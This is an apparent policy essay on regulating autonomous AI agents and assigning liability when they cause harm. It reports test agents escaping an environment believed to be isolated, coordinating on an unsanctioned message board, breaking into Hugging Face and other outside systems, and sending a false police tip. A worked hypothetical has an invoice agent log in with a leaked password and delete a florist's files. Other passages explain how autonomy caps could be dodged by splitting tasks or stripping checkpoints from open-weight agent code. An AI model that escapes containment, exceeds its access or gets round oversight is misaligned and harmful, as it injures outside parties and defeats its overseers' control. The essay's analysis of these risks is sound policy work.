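| Cihon's proposal | Authorities that apply existing laws | Whatever each existing law specifies | Nothing new | That of the existing laws |
| Singapore's framework | The organisation itself | A plan to deploy an agent | Nothing | None; voluntary guidance |
| AI AGENT Act | FTC | Access to a large online platform on a user's behalf | Unregistered access, self-dealing, secondary use of personal data | None unless Congress passes it |

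The Autonomy Passport is the proposal closest to a licence, but despite its name, it would require registration based on what an agent can do rather than how autonomously it works. A coding agent that runs programs would need to be registered even if it were constantly supervised, while an agent that answers complaints without supervision might not. Registration would record the agent's abilities, where it may operate, how the company tested it and whom to call in an emergency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could suspend a dangerous deployment.

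The Center for AI Policy also recommends two measures that would limit autonomy directly. The first is software guardrails that would confine high-capability agents to actions approved in advance. The second would require a physician, compliance officer, grid engineer or similar professional to approve any action that could endanger life, move large sums or alter critical infrastructure. The effect of this second rule on business would depend heavily on how "large sums" is defined. A $1 million threshold would barely affect an ordinary accounts department, while a $1,000 threshold would require human approval for much of its work.

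Interface proposes that liability follow control, as in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which shifts responsibility away from the person in the car while the car drives itself. If the law held developers of level 5 agents to a higher standard of care, they might prefer to sell level 3 or 4 agents that ask before making a payment. Interface's brief is inconsistent about where responsibility shifts, which could determine who is liable for a level 3 agent. The summary puts the start of the shift at level 3, but the main analysis treats users as in charge up to and including that level. Interface leaves to further research whether level 5 agents should need official authorisation in high-risk settings, which would be a full licence.

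Cihon's approach needs no new licensing office, because laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cybercrime already exist. A consumer agency might, for example, pursue a company that advertised its agent as fully under the user's control when the user had no practical way to stop it. But an authority concerned about autonomy would have to rely on a law written for a different purpose. An agent that worked alone for a month, harmed nobody and matched its advertising might give the authority no grounds to act.

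Singapore's framework adapts the five levels into four degrees of human involvement, from a person who approves every step to one who only observes. IMDA treats autonomy as one factor in how likely an agent is to make mistakes, along with task complexity and exposure to outside systems. The damage a mistake does depends on other factors, such as whether the agent can alter data and whether anyone can reverse the change. The framework advises organisations to give agents only the tools they need and to have them follow written procedures for routine work. It recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when an agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

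IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale", so it does not aim to keep a person in every task. Organisations can legally ignore its advice, but the advice could still matter in a lawsuit. Interface points out that courts consider policymakers' guidance when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

### What the AI AGENT Act would change

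Senator Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. It is the only one of these designs written as a statute, but it would mainly let agents do more. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, large platforms would have to let users appoint agents to shop, post and manage accounts for them "on the same terms as a user". Platforms could not shut out independent agents or favour their own.

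In return, agents and their providers would take on duties like those of a trustee. An agent would have to follow the user's instructions and reasonable expectations, avoid foreseeable harm, act with the care of a prudent person and keep real-time records. No contract could waive these duties, and the FTC could remove a provider from the register for violating them. The June discussion draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would let providers register by vouching for themselves, then give the FTC or an independent certification body 180 days to evaluate the registration. When setting a fine, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation.

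The draft sets no cap on autonomy, and none of these duties depends on how long an agent acts alone. A shopping agent could order a family's groceries every week for a year without asking anyone, if that was what the family wanted. However, the draft lets the FTC set the "authorized scope of delegated access" for particular commercial settings, based on privacy, financial security and personal safety. This may allow the FTC to impose a cap, for example by requiring a person's confirmation before an agent empties a savings account.

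### The call to ban fully autonomous agents

In a 2025 paper, Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, went further than any of these designs. They argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints that people set in advance. They assessed several levels of agent against values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control.

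Mitchell and colleagues argue that an unreliable agent, even one without bad intentions, can do serious damage if it can take any action that code makes possible and nobody is in a position to notice. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft before people compared the different warning systems and found the error. An automatic response would have left no time for that comparison. Agents under some human control can still save people a great deal of work, so on this view the final step to full autonomy adds a lot of risk for a modest gain. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reaches the same conclusion but uses "fully autonomous" only for AI that can develop its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight.

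A later attack on Hugging Face itself gave the argument some support. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broken into part of Hugging Face's systems. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, METR found that about 700 agents carried out the attack and that more than 1,200 had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate it. A ban on developing such agents might have applied, but a ban on selling or deploying them would not have, because OpenAI was still testing them. The incident also weakens the case for allowing level 5 agents in closed environments, since developers can be wrong about whether an environment is closed.

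One reply is that autonomy alone is a poor guide to danger. An agent that sorts copies of old files overnight can do little harm even if nobody approves its actions, whereas an agent connected to a power grid can do great harm even if it asks permission for most of them. This favours the Center for AI Policy's approach of requiring approval for particular dangerous actions. Another reply is that a country that obeyed the ban could be slower than one that did not, and so at a disadvantage in missile defence and financial trading. Drexler expected competition in these fields to force people to hand over tactical decisions. But the 1980 alarm shows that speed can also be dangerous, so this reply is stronger for intercepting missiles than for launching them.

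The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, is more cautious about regulation in general. It advises policymakers to gather evidence first, for example by letting companies try new systems under a regulator's supervision, and to write prescriptive rules later. This advice would have been easier to accept before the laboratory incident of July 2026, but legislators cannot infer from that one incident how to regulate an agent that books hotels.

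The ban's biggest problem as a legal rule is how to define full autonomy. A coding agent that writes and runs programs for hours comes close to full autonomy in Mitchell's sense. It falls outside the definition in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* if a person sets its goal and supervises it responsibly. It is below level 5 on the scale of Feng, McDonald and Zhang if the user has any way to give it input while it works. A legislature that chose Mitchell's definition could ban a common product. If it chose level 5, a developer might avoid the ban by adding a comment box, even if nobody used it.

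### Measuring autonomy from outside

To enforce any of these limits, a regulator would need a test that did not rely on the developer's word. In 2025, Cihon and colleagues proposed that inspectors read the software built around the model and score it for what the agent can affect and how far people can oversee it. This is cheap, and safe because nobody has to run the agent. But Feng, McDonald and Zhang object that inspectors cannot tell from code alone how an agent and its user interact.

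They propose an "assisted evaluation" instead. The tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent on a series of tasks without help. If the agent reaches the pass mark on all of them, it counts as level 5. If not, a standby user approves or rejects its actions, as at level 4. In later rounds, the user gives advice and then shares the work. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed to pass.

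This procedure measures how much supervision an agent needs, rather than the supervision it actually gets, which would be the concern of a law. The loss-making vending-machine agent at the *Wall Street Journal* would probably fail a test of running a profitable shop alone, so it would receive a lower autonomy level than a competent shopkeeping agent, even if both ran unsupervised. A rule based on these levels would therefore place fewer restrictions on the less reliable agent.

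A regulator could correct this by dropping the pass mark and testing whether the checkpoints work. The tester would give the agent a job that requires a payment, ignore its requests for approval and see whether any money moved. The checkpoint works only if the agent waits for approval instead of treating silence as consent. This test would be quick to run and easy to explain to a court.

A certificate would still cover only the settings the tester used. On the essay's scale, the user of a level 4 agent can choose beforehand which actions need approval, and IMDA suggests letting users set their own approval threshold for purchases. If a company raises that threshold from $100 to $1 million, its agent moves most of the way from level 4 to level 5, even though the developer has changed nothing. A certificate could allow for this only by covering the most permissive settings. Otherwise, the developer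 would have to lock the settings, or the law would have to apply to the deployer who chooses them.

Even the right settings do not guarantee that the user is really involved. Feng, McDonald and Zhang compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that can do so once the user gives a simple approval. They consider the two similarly risky, although the agents are at different levels of autonomy.

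Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, suggests regulating agents according to their sequences of actions, a measure that depends less on labels. Existing rules often use the scale of computation to estimate danger, which misses abilities that arise from the computing an agent does while it works. An inspector could apply Osogami's idea by counting, from the logs, how many actions an agent took between human decisions. But a simple count would rate reading 500 files as more autonomous than transferring a company's entire savings once. The law would have to give more weight to actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, and it would then be regulating consequences as much as autonomy.

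### Splitting a task to stay under the limit

Suppose a law forbade any agent to take more than ten actions without human approval, and a company's invoice run took sixty. The company could split the run among six agents, with ten actions each, and write a short script that started each agent when the previous one had saved its file. Every agent would comply with the law, but the payments would still go out without human approval. This would be modular deployment without human decisions, as in many of the n8n workflows.

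The five-level scale has the same weakness, because its "user" can be either a person or another AI. An agent that constantly consults its user is at level 3 even if that user is a second agent. A company could build a system from agents certified at level 2 or 3, each working closely with the next, and involve a person only in the first request. The definition makes sense for engineers who need to know how agents will interact, but a statute would have to count only human involvement.

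Legislators could treat linked components as a single system, as the European Commission's draft guidelines do when the components together influence a decision about a person. They would then have to decide where the system ends. Most programs in a large company eventually pass data to others, so a broad definition could treat all the software in an accounts department as one agent. A narrower rule could prohibit splitting a task to avoid the limit. American law similarly makes it a crime to break up cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. Intent to avoid the limit would be hard to prove with software, because engineers also divide tasks to make them cheaper and more reliable.

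Agents can also pass work to agents at other companies. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act would forbid this unless the user had expressly and specifically authorised it and the receiving agent had the same duties. That would stop a provider from escaping its duties by subcontracting, but a person would not have to approve what the second agent did.

A company would find it much harder to avoid a checkpoint on the final action by splitting an agent into smaller programs. If a clerk has to approve every payment above $5,000, it makes no difference whether one agent or sixty small programs prepared it. The company could divide the payment itself, but an inspector can add up payments to the same supplier far more easily than decide which programs make up an agent. However, the rule would cover less, because a person would approve only payments, deletions and similar actions, and agents would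 be free to do everything that came before.

### Open-weight models and unregistered agents

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download a model and run it on their own computers. Turning such a model into an agent takes fairly simple software that gives the model a goal, carries out the action it chooses, reports the result and repeats. Removing a checkpoint may mean deleting a few lines of this code. A certifier can test the version a company sells but has no control over a version somebody has rebuilt in private. A ban on publishing weights would restrict far more than autonomy and could not recall the copies people already have.

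Checking agents when they try to use important resources may be more practical. The newsletter AI Frontiers suggests that agents could be required to identify themselves and supply further information before they open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. Under Senator Warner's draft, a person who runs an agent for their own use would count as a provider and have to register before the agent could use a platform's interface. The platform could turn away unregistered agents without anyone having to find the computer running the model.

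Agents could avoid that check by controlling the user's own browser and dealing with the platform as if they were the user. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address such agents. They would not need the official interface, and the platform might have trouble telling them from customers. AI Frontiers also warns that any system of agent IDs has to handle agents that people clone, merge or develop into separate versions. Otherwise, thousands of altered copies could operate under the identity of the one agent that a certifier had tested.

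Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, would register each agent as a legal object tied to an identified person or company, with a way to revoke its authority. They want organisations to admit only registered agents, but they believe most organisations already have unapproved agents in use, often without their directors' knowledge. A registration law would mostly affect companies that sell agents openly and need contracts, bank accounts and access to platforms. It would have much less effect on an employee who quietly runs an open-weight model on a laptop, at least until the agent tried to make a payment through a bank that checked for registration.

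## Who pays when an agent causes harm

Liability can apply even if an agent is unregistered, because a claim depends on the harm rather than on registration. Whether liability discourages autonomy depends on whether victims can win their cases and whether closer supervision would have reduced what the company paid.

### One deleted folder, three defendants

Suppose a hotel chain uses an agent to settle its invoices, and a clerk tells it to resolve every disputed invoice by Friday. One comes from a self-employed florist and has no delivery note. The agent finds the password to the florist's online storage, which she once emailed to the hotel by mistake. It logs in to look for the note, wrongly concludes that two folders are duplicates, and deletes one. The deleted folder held her family photographs and $30,000 worth of orders for the wedding season. Nobody at the hotel told the agent to log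 in or delete anything. A software company built the agent on a model that it rents from an AI laboratory.

The florist cannot sue the agent. Solicitors Journal, a British legal magazine, explains that AI agents have no legal personality, so they cannot own property, enter contracts in their own right or be liable for anything. She has to sue a person or company instead, and what she must prove depends on which one she sues.

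| Route | Clerk (user) | Hotel (deployer) | Software company or laboratory (developer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency law | The clerk authorised the login | The agent's act counts as the hotel's own | The developer was acting for the hotel and wronged her |
| Negligence | The clerk's instructions were careless | The hotel set up or supervised the agent carelessly, and her loss was foreseeable | The developer owed care to a stranger and built or tested the agent carelessly |
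| Product liability | Normally no claim | Normally no claim, unless the hotel altered the agent | The agent is a product, was defective and caused a loss that the law covers |

The clerk is the least promising defendant, because the clerk gave an ordinary instruction and probably has little money. The hotel and the two developers can pay, but each can blame the others. The hotel did not design the agent, the software company did not choose which emails the agent could read, and the laboratory had never heard of the hotel.

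### Agency law without a wrongdoer

If a human bookkeeper had deleted the folder in the course of work, the florist would have a strong claim against the hotel. Employers must pay for wrongs that their employees commit on the job, even if they chose and supervised those employees carefully. Lawyers call this vicarious liability or, in the United States, respondeat superior. Applied to AI agents, it would amount to strict liability for deployers.

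The difficulty is that the employee must have committed a legal wrong. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that software with no legal duties cannot breach one, so the company behind it has no breach to answer for. The Institute favours giving agents duties of their own and criticises the alternative, in which courts treat an agent's action as if a human had done it. That alternative would work well enough in the florist's case, since a human bookkeeper who used her password and deleted her files would plainly be at fault. It is harder to apply when an agent does something no person could do, such as placing ten thousand orders in a minute.

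English law has the same gap. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers, published a legal statement on liability for non-deliberate harm caused by AI. According to Solicitors Journal, the Taskforce considers vicarious liability difficult to apply directly to AI, although an employer may still have to pay when an employee's use of AI causes harm. This gives employers an incentive to remove people from the process. If the clerk carelessly dismissed a notice that the agent was about to open an outside account, the hotel would be liable for the clerk's carelessness. Had the hotel removed the clerk from the process, the florist would lose that claim and have to show that the hotel itself was careless.

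Agency law works better for contracts. Courts have long held companies to the deals their machines make. In *Quoine v B2C2*, decided in Singapore in 2020, a fault in a trading platform's systems led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. Most of the judges decided whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake by looking at what its programmer knew when writing the program. That test is sensible for software that follows fixed rules, because the programmer can work out what it will do at any given price. But no programmer wrote the step in which the hotel's agent tried the florist's password, so a court applying the same test would find that nobody had any relevant state of mind.

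An American job applicant has used agency law against a company that supplies AI. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's recruitment software. He was rejected every time, once at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after applying. US discrimination law makes an employer's agents liable as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was such an agent, because employers had allegedly handed it their traditional job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 Lin let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

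*Mobley v. Workday* comes closer than most cases to making a supplier's liability depend on its software's autonomy. Judge Lin reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, took part in deciding which candidates went forward rather than simply applying the employer's criteria. Under this reasoning, a supplier can reduce its exposure by selling a tool that leaves the judgement to the employer. But the judge counted recommending candidates, as well as rejecting them, as taking part in the decision, so having a recruiter sign off at the end might not help. The florist could not use the ruling, because it depends on employment discrimination statutes.

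### Proving carelessness

The florist's best claim is probably that the hotel was negligent. She must show that the hotel owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure foreseeably caused her loss. She could argue that an agent for settling invoices didn't need to use passwords from old emails, and that the hotel could have required approval before the agent deleted anything. She could also cite Singapore's guidance, which recommends human approval before irreversible actions.

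The hotel would reply that it bought a reputable product, followed the instructions and processed thousands of invoices without trouble. Solicitors Journal doubts that courts can easily define reasonable care for a system whose behaviour the deployer cannot predict. The doubt is fair, but it should not defeat every claim. A victim usually has to show that this kind of harm was foreseeable, not that anyone could have predicted each step. A company that gives an agent permission to delete files can foresee that it may delete the wrong ones. Each published incident also weakens the argument that nobody expected an agent to enter an outside account.

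To win a case against the developers, the florist would need evidence she does not have, such as test results, training methods and earlier complaints. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules and has drafted model bills on liability, says that contracts between businesses routinely shift responsibility from the largest developers to smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the underlying model. It calls proving negligence or a defect "an impossible burden" when the relevant choices are hidden inside a few laboratories. That overstates the difficulty for a large company with good lawyers, because courts can order a defendant to hand over documents, but it is close to the truth for a florist who has lost $30,000, since expert witnesses alone could cost more than she would recover.

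Even if she proved carelessness, she could still lose. Courts in England and much of the United States are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility to the victim. Her lawyer would therefore argue that deleting the files damaged her property, but courts have not settled whether data counts as property for this purpose.

A customer has an easier case than a stranger. In February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for misleading advice from its website chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot said that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the website said the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, as the tribunal understood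 it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision in Moffatt does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. The case is still useful because the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, so the chatbot's independence did not matter. The problem of financial loss did not arise either, because the airline had a commercial relationship with its customer and owed a duty to give accurate information.

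Negligence law does make autonomy costlier if judges regard a missing checkpoint as careless. The hotel would then have a reason to add one before deletions, though not before every step. But in some professions, judges might come to regard failing to use AI as negligent, a possibility that 5RB, a London barristers' chambers, lists among the topics in the Taskforce's statement. A doctor who ignored a reliable diagnostic system might one day face such a claim. The doctor's duty would be to use the system, not necessarily to let it act alone. However, a court that had seen people repeatedly overrule correct advice might not regard human approval as the careful option.

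### Rules against blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from using the defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law applies equally to the hotel and the two developers.

The rule matters because of how courts treat causation. If a company leaves a ladder outside and a burglar uses it to break into a house, the burglar's own decision may relieve the company of responsibility. A company with a very independent agent could argue that the agent's choice does the same. AB 316 rules out that argument before agents become capable enough to make it persuasive.

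AB 316 bars the defence that the agent did it by itself, but leaves other defences in place. The hotel may still dispute that its conduct caused the loss, argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, or blame the software company. In practice, the argument that nobody could have foreseen the agent's action is close to the barred defence, and judges will have to separate the two. The florist still has to prove negligence or another recognised wrong. AB 316 therefore doesn't penalise companies for giving agents autonomy, but without it a company might have lowered its liability by supervising its agent less.

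British authorities have reached a similar position without a new statute. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's conclusion that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime. Contract, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and defamation remain available. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the final version says more about non-delegable duties, which an organisation cannot escape by giving the work to somebody else. The usual example is a hospital's duty to its patients. If courts applied that doctrine to AI, a hospital could not avoid responsibility by having an agent do the work. The taskforce's statement is not binding, and the florist would still have no such relationship with the hotel.

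In October 2026, four regulators covering competition and consumer protection, finance, data protection and communications addressed the subject through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents, which act for an individual. Karen Croxson of the Competition and Markets Authority had already said at an event in Parliament that businesses remain responsible for what their agents say and do, according to DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*.

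On 24 November, the day Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain, the CMA (2026) announced that ordinary consumer law applied to it. Meta must describe the product clearly, include all key information and use fair terms. A clause that made customers bear the cost of every mistaken purchase might be unfair. The CMA can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, so it can act without waiting for a customer to sue. These duties cover only how a company treats its customers, so they do not limit how long Muse may work unsupervised and would not help a stranger whose files it deleted.

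Financial regulators place responsibility even higher in the company. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority tells banks that their boards and senior managers "remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions". Solicitors Journal points out that being accountable to a regulator does not settle who must compensate a victim. This accountability may still improve supervision, because a director who must personally explain an agent's decisions has reason to keep a record of them.

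### Whether an agent is a product

Product liability would let the florist sue the developer without showing that anyone was careless. She would have to show that the agent was a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused her loss. In the United States, it is uncertain whether an agent counts as a product, because courts developed the law for physical goods and have often treated software as a service.

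After a 14-year-old boy who had used Character.AI's chatbot intensively killed himself, his mother sued the company in Florida. In May 2025 the judge allowed product liability claims to go ahead where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas and expressions in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeal court could rule on the point. The judge's reasoning fits an agent that deletes a folder better than it fits a chatbot, because the complaint is about what the software did rather than what it expressed.

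In many American states, a claimant who alleges a bad design must also show that a safer, practical alternative existed. For an autonomous agent, that alternative is often easy to describe. The software company could have sold the same agent with a prompt asking for a person's approval before the agent deleted files or used a password from an email. If other companies already sold such a version, the florist would have a strong argument. The developer could reply that constant prompts would make the agent useless, but that answer is more convincing for opening files than for deleting them. Design-defect law can therefore make some kinds of autonomy more expensive, even if no statute mentions autonomy.

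### The revised EU directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. According to Solicitors Journal, it applies whether the software is sold alone or built into a device. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based claims about AI, so the directive is now the EU's main common rule on compensation.

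Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider how the developer presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it and whether it can learn after its release. The software company would be liable as the manufacturer, and the laboratory could be liable as the maker of a defective component. Neither can use a contract to exclude this liability towards an injured person.

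The directive also deals with the florist's lack of evidence. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose what it knows. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or failed to meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either or both once she shows that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

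A developer has several defences:

- The defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This fails if the defect came from the developer's own software or updates, or from a missing safety update, while the product was still under its control.
- The defect resulted from complying with legal requirements.
- Nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Member states may choose not to allow this defence.
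- For the maker of a component, the defect lay in the design of the whole product or in the manufacturer's instructions.

The laboratory could use the last of these defences, arguing that the software company caused the problem by giving the model permission to delete files. The defence about undiscoverable defects depends on whether anyone could have known about the defect, not on whether this developer did. After the incidents of 2026, a developer would struggle to convince a court that no expert could have expected an agent to enter an outside system.

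The directive's main weakness for agents is the limited range of harm it covers. Individuals can claim compensation under it for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination, and companies cannot claim.

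The florist could therefore claim for the deleted photographs but not for the deleted order book, so she would get nothing for the $30,000 in orders. She might get only the cost of trying to recover the photographs, unless her national law allows compensation for emotional loss. The directive also would not cover the harm if an agent paid a fraudster, rejected a job applicant because of her age or published a customer's medical file. These are typical risks of office agents. The directive is much better suited to harm caused by a surgical robot or an insulin pump.

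The hotel, which decided how much the agent could do alone, would normally owe nothing under the directive. It would become liable as a manufacturer only if it substantially modified the agent. The developer therefore pays for the consequences of settings that its customer chooses. The developer could respond by locking those settings, refusing to sell agents without checkpoints, or adding the expected cost to the price.

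The presumption about safety rules could make autonomy costlier in high-risk products. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a medical device that nobody could effectively oversee would break Article 14. If a patient came to harm that oversight was supposed to prevent, the court would presume that the device was defective, which would make it easier to sue over than a properly supervised one. This would not affect the invoice agent, which is not high-risk.

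### Agents that broke in during tests

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several cases in 2026 in which agents being tested entered systems belonging to others. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists more: OpenAI's agents also broke into a nonpublic Medicare portal of the Australian government, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and Google revealed that Gemini had hacked three companies. In these cases the developer was also the deployer, and no customer had given a careless instruction. Even so, it is unclear whether the main American hacking law applies to anyone.

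That law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Some of its offences require only recklessness about the damage, or no fault about it at all, but the access itself must be intentional. An engineer who starts a test in what looks like a closed environment does not intend to enter Hugging Face's servers. The agent may have sought that access deliberately, in the everyday sense, but prosecutors cannot charge it because it is not a person. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, as warning that an agent might do what would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

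The victim of a break-in can also bring a civil claim under the Act, but must first establish a violation. The Act also bars civil suits under it for the negligent design or manufacture of software. Congress added this exclusion long before AI agents existed, to protect companies whose programs had security flaws. It now also protects developers from the most natural complaint about an agent that breaks in, which is that they designed it negligently.

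The law does apply to a company that deliberately sends an agent somewhere. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent shops on Amazon from inside the user's account. In March 2026 a federal judge in California found that Amazon was likely to succeed, because Perplexity had the users' permission but not Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out. An appeals court then suspended the order while it considered the case. Because Perplexity knew its agent was going to Amazon, the agent's autonomy did not make intent harder to establish.

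The florist's case is closer to Hugging Face's. The hotel did not know about the password, and neither developer knew about the florist. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the hotel had found out about such logins and let them continue. Otherwise, the law gives companies no reason to supervise agents more closely, and a company that watches its agent may gain the knowledge that makes it criminally liable.

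Victims can still sue under state law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both be used to hold companies accountable. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he praises the common law for applying old principles to new situations. He nevertheless urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, which suggests he has limited confidence in how widely those principles would apply.

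Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model for a negligent breach of the rules on systemic risk or cybersecurity, without proving intent. It has had this power since August 2026, and the fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the money does not go to the victims.

### Lawsuits in place of new rules

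The Trump administration prefers liability to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, also argues that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

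In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. The White House's new AI task force responded by telling developers to report incidents at once and repair any harm, but it did not specify a penalty. The companies had also signed safety commitments in September, which Trump called "morally binding". Neither document gives the florist grounds to sue, though a company that publicly promises safeguards and omits them might face a complaint of deceptive trade practice.

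Relying on existing liability law requires courts to know whom to hold liable, and there are few precedents. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that legal experts doubt whether existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. Both the developer and the deployer shape an agent's behaviour, which makes it harder to assign responsibility. Two months later, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still found major gaps in the law, especially for model developers. The policy therefore puts little pressure on developers until judges or Congress fill those gaps.

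Three bills would do so in different ways. None was law in early December 2026.

| Bill | Who would be liable | What the claimant or prosecutor would have to show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and operators of agents that hack | Inadequate safeguards by the developer, or a reckless deployment by the operator | Announced on 1 October 2026; reports conflict on whether it has been introduced |
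| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers | Harm caused by the agent, even if the developer took reasonable care | Draft released in October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Mainly developers | A defective design, a missing warning, a broken warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product | Introduced in September 2025 |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, are behind the AI Agent Accountability Act. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reported on 2 October that they had announced plans to introduce it, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that they already had. The bill would amend the hacking law so that prosecutors need not show that a developer intended the break-in. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer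 would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, and an operator would be liable if it knew its agent would recklessly cause damage. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

Under the bill, the florist could realistically sue the software company. If the company's tests had shown that the agent tried any password it found, the company should have known the danger. The hotel would probably not be liable, because it had no such knowledge. Because an operator's liability would depend on what it knew, a cautious company might avoid looking closely at its agent's logs. The bill would also make one kind of autonomy, the freedom to enter other computers, more expensive for developers. They could respond by blocking outside logins or requiring approval for them, while letting the agent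 do everything else alone.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would do more for victims. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The florist would no longer need to prove what happened inside the laboratory. But a developer that had built in every sensible checkpoint would pay for her loss just as a reckless one would. The bill would therefore discourage autonomy only to the extent that unsupervised agents cause more harm. It would also make the developer pay even though the deployer often decides how closely to supervise the agent. A hotel that expected the developer to pay would have less reason to keep a clerk involved, unless the developer's contract required it.

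One version of strict liability would depend more directly on autonomy. Solicitors Journal describes how some commentators compare AI agents to animals. Under the common law, the keeper of a domesticated animal typically pays only if at fault or aware that the animal is dangerous, while the keeper of a wild animal may be liable regardless. A predictable tool would be like a domesticated animal, and a highly autonomous agent with broad permissions would be more like a wild one. Companies would then have a clear financial reason to limit what their agents did alone, because doing so could move them from strict liability to negligence. Courts would have to decide how much autonomy makes an agent "wild", and a licence based on autonomy levels has the same problem. None of the three bills adopts the comparison.

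The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products, removing the doubt about whether software qualifies. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a deployer would be treated as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. If the developer is in court and solvent, the court would have to dismiss a deployer that did neither from the case. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would take its place and could later seek repayment from it.

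The hotel used the agent as its developer intended, so it would be dismissed from the florist's case even if the agent had run for months without supervision. It would have to pay only if the software company became insolvent or could not be sued. That gives a deployer reason to choose a solvent supplier, but little reason to supervise the agent. The pressure to limit autonomy would fall on the developer, since a version that asked before deleting files would be an obvious safer alternative. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to waive claims or unreasonably limit their liability, which addresses part of the Future of Life Institute's complaint.

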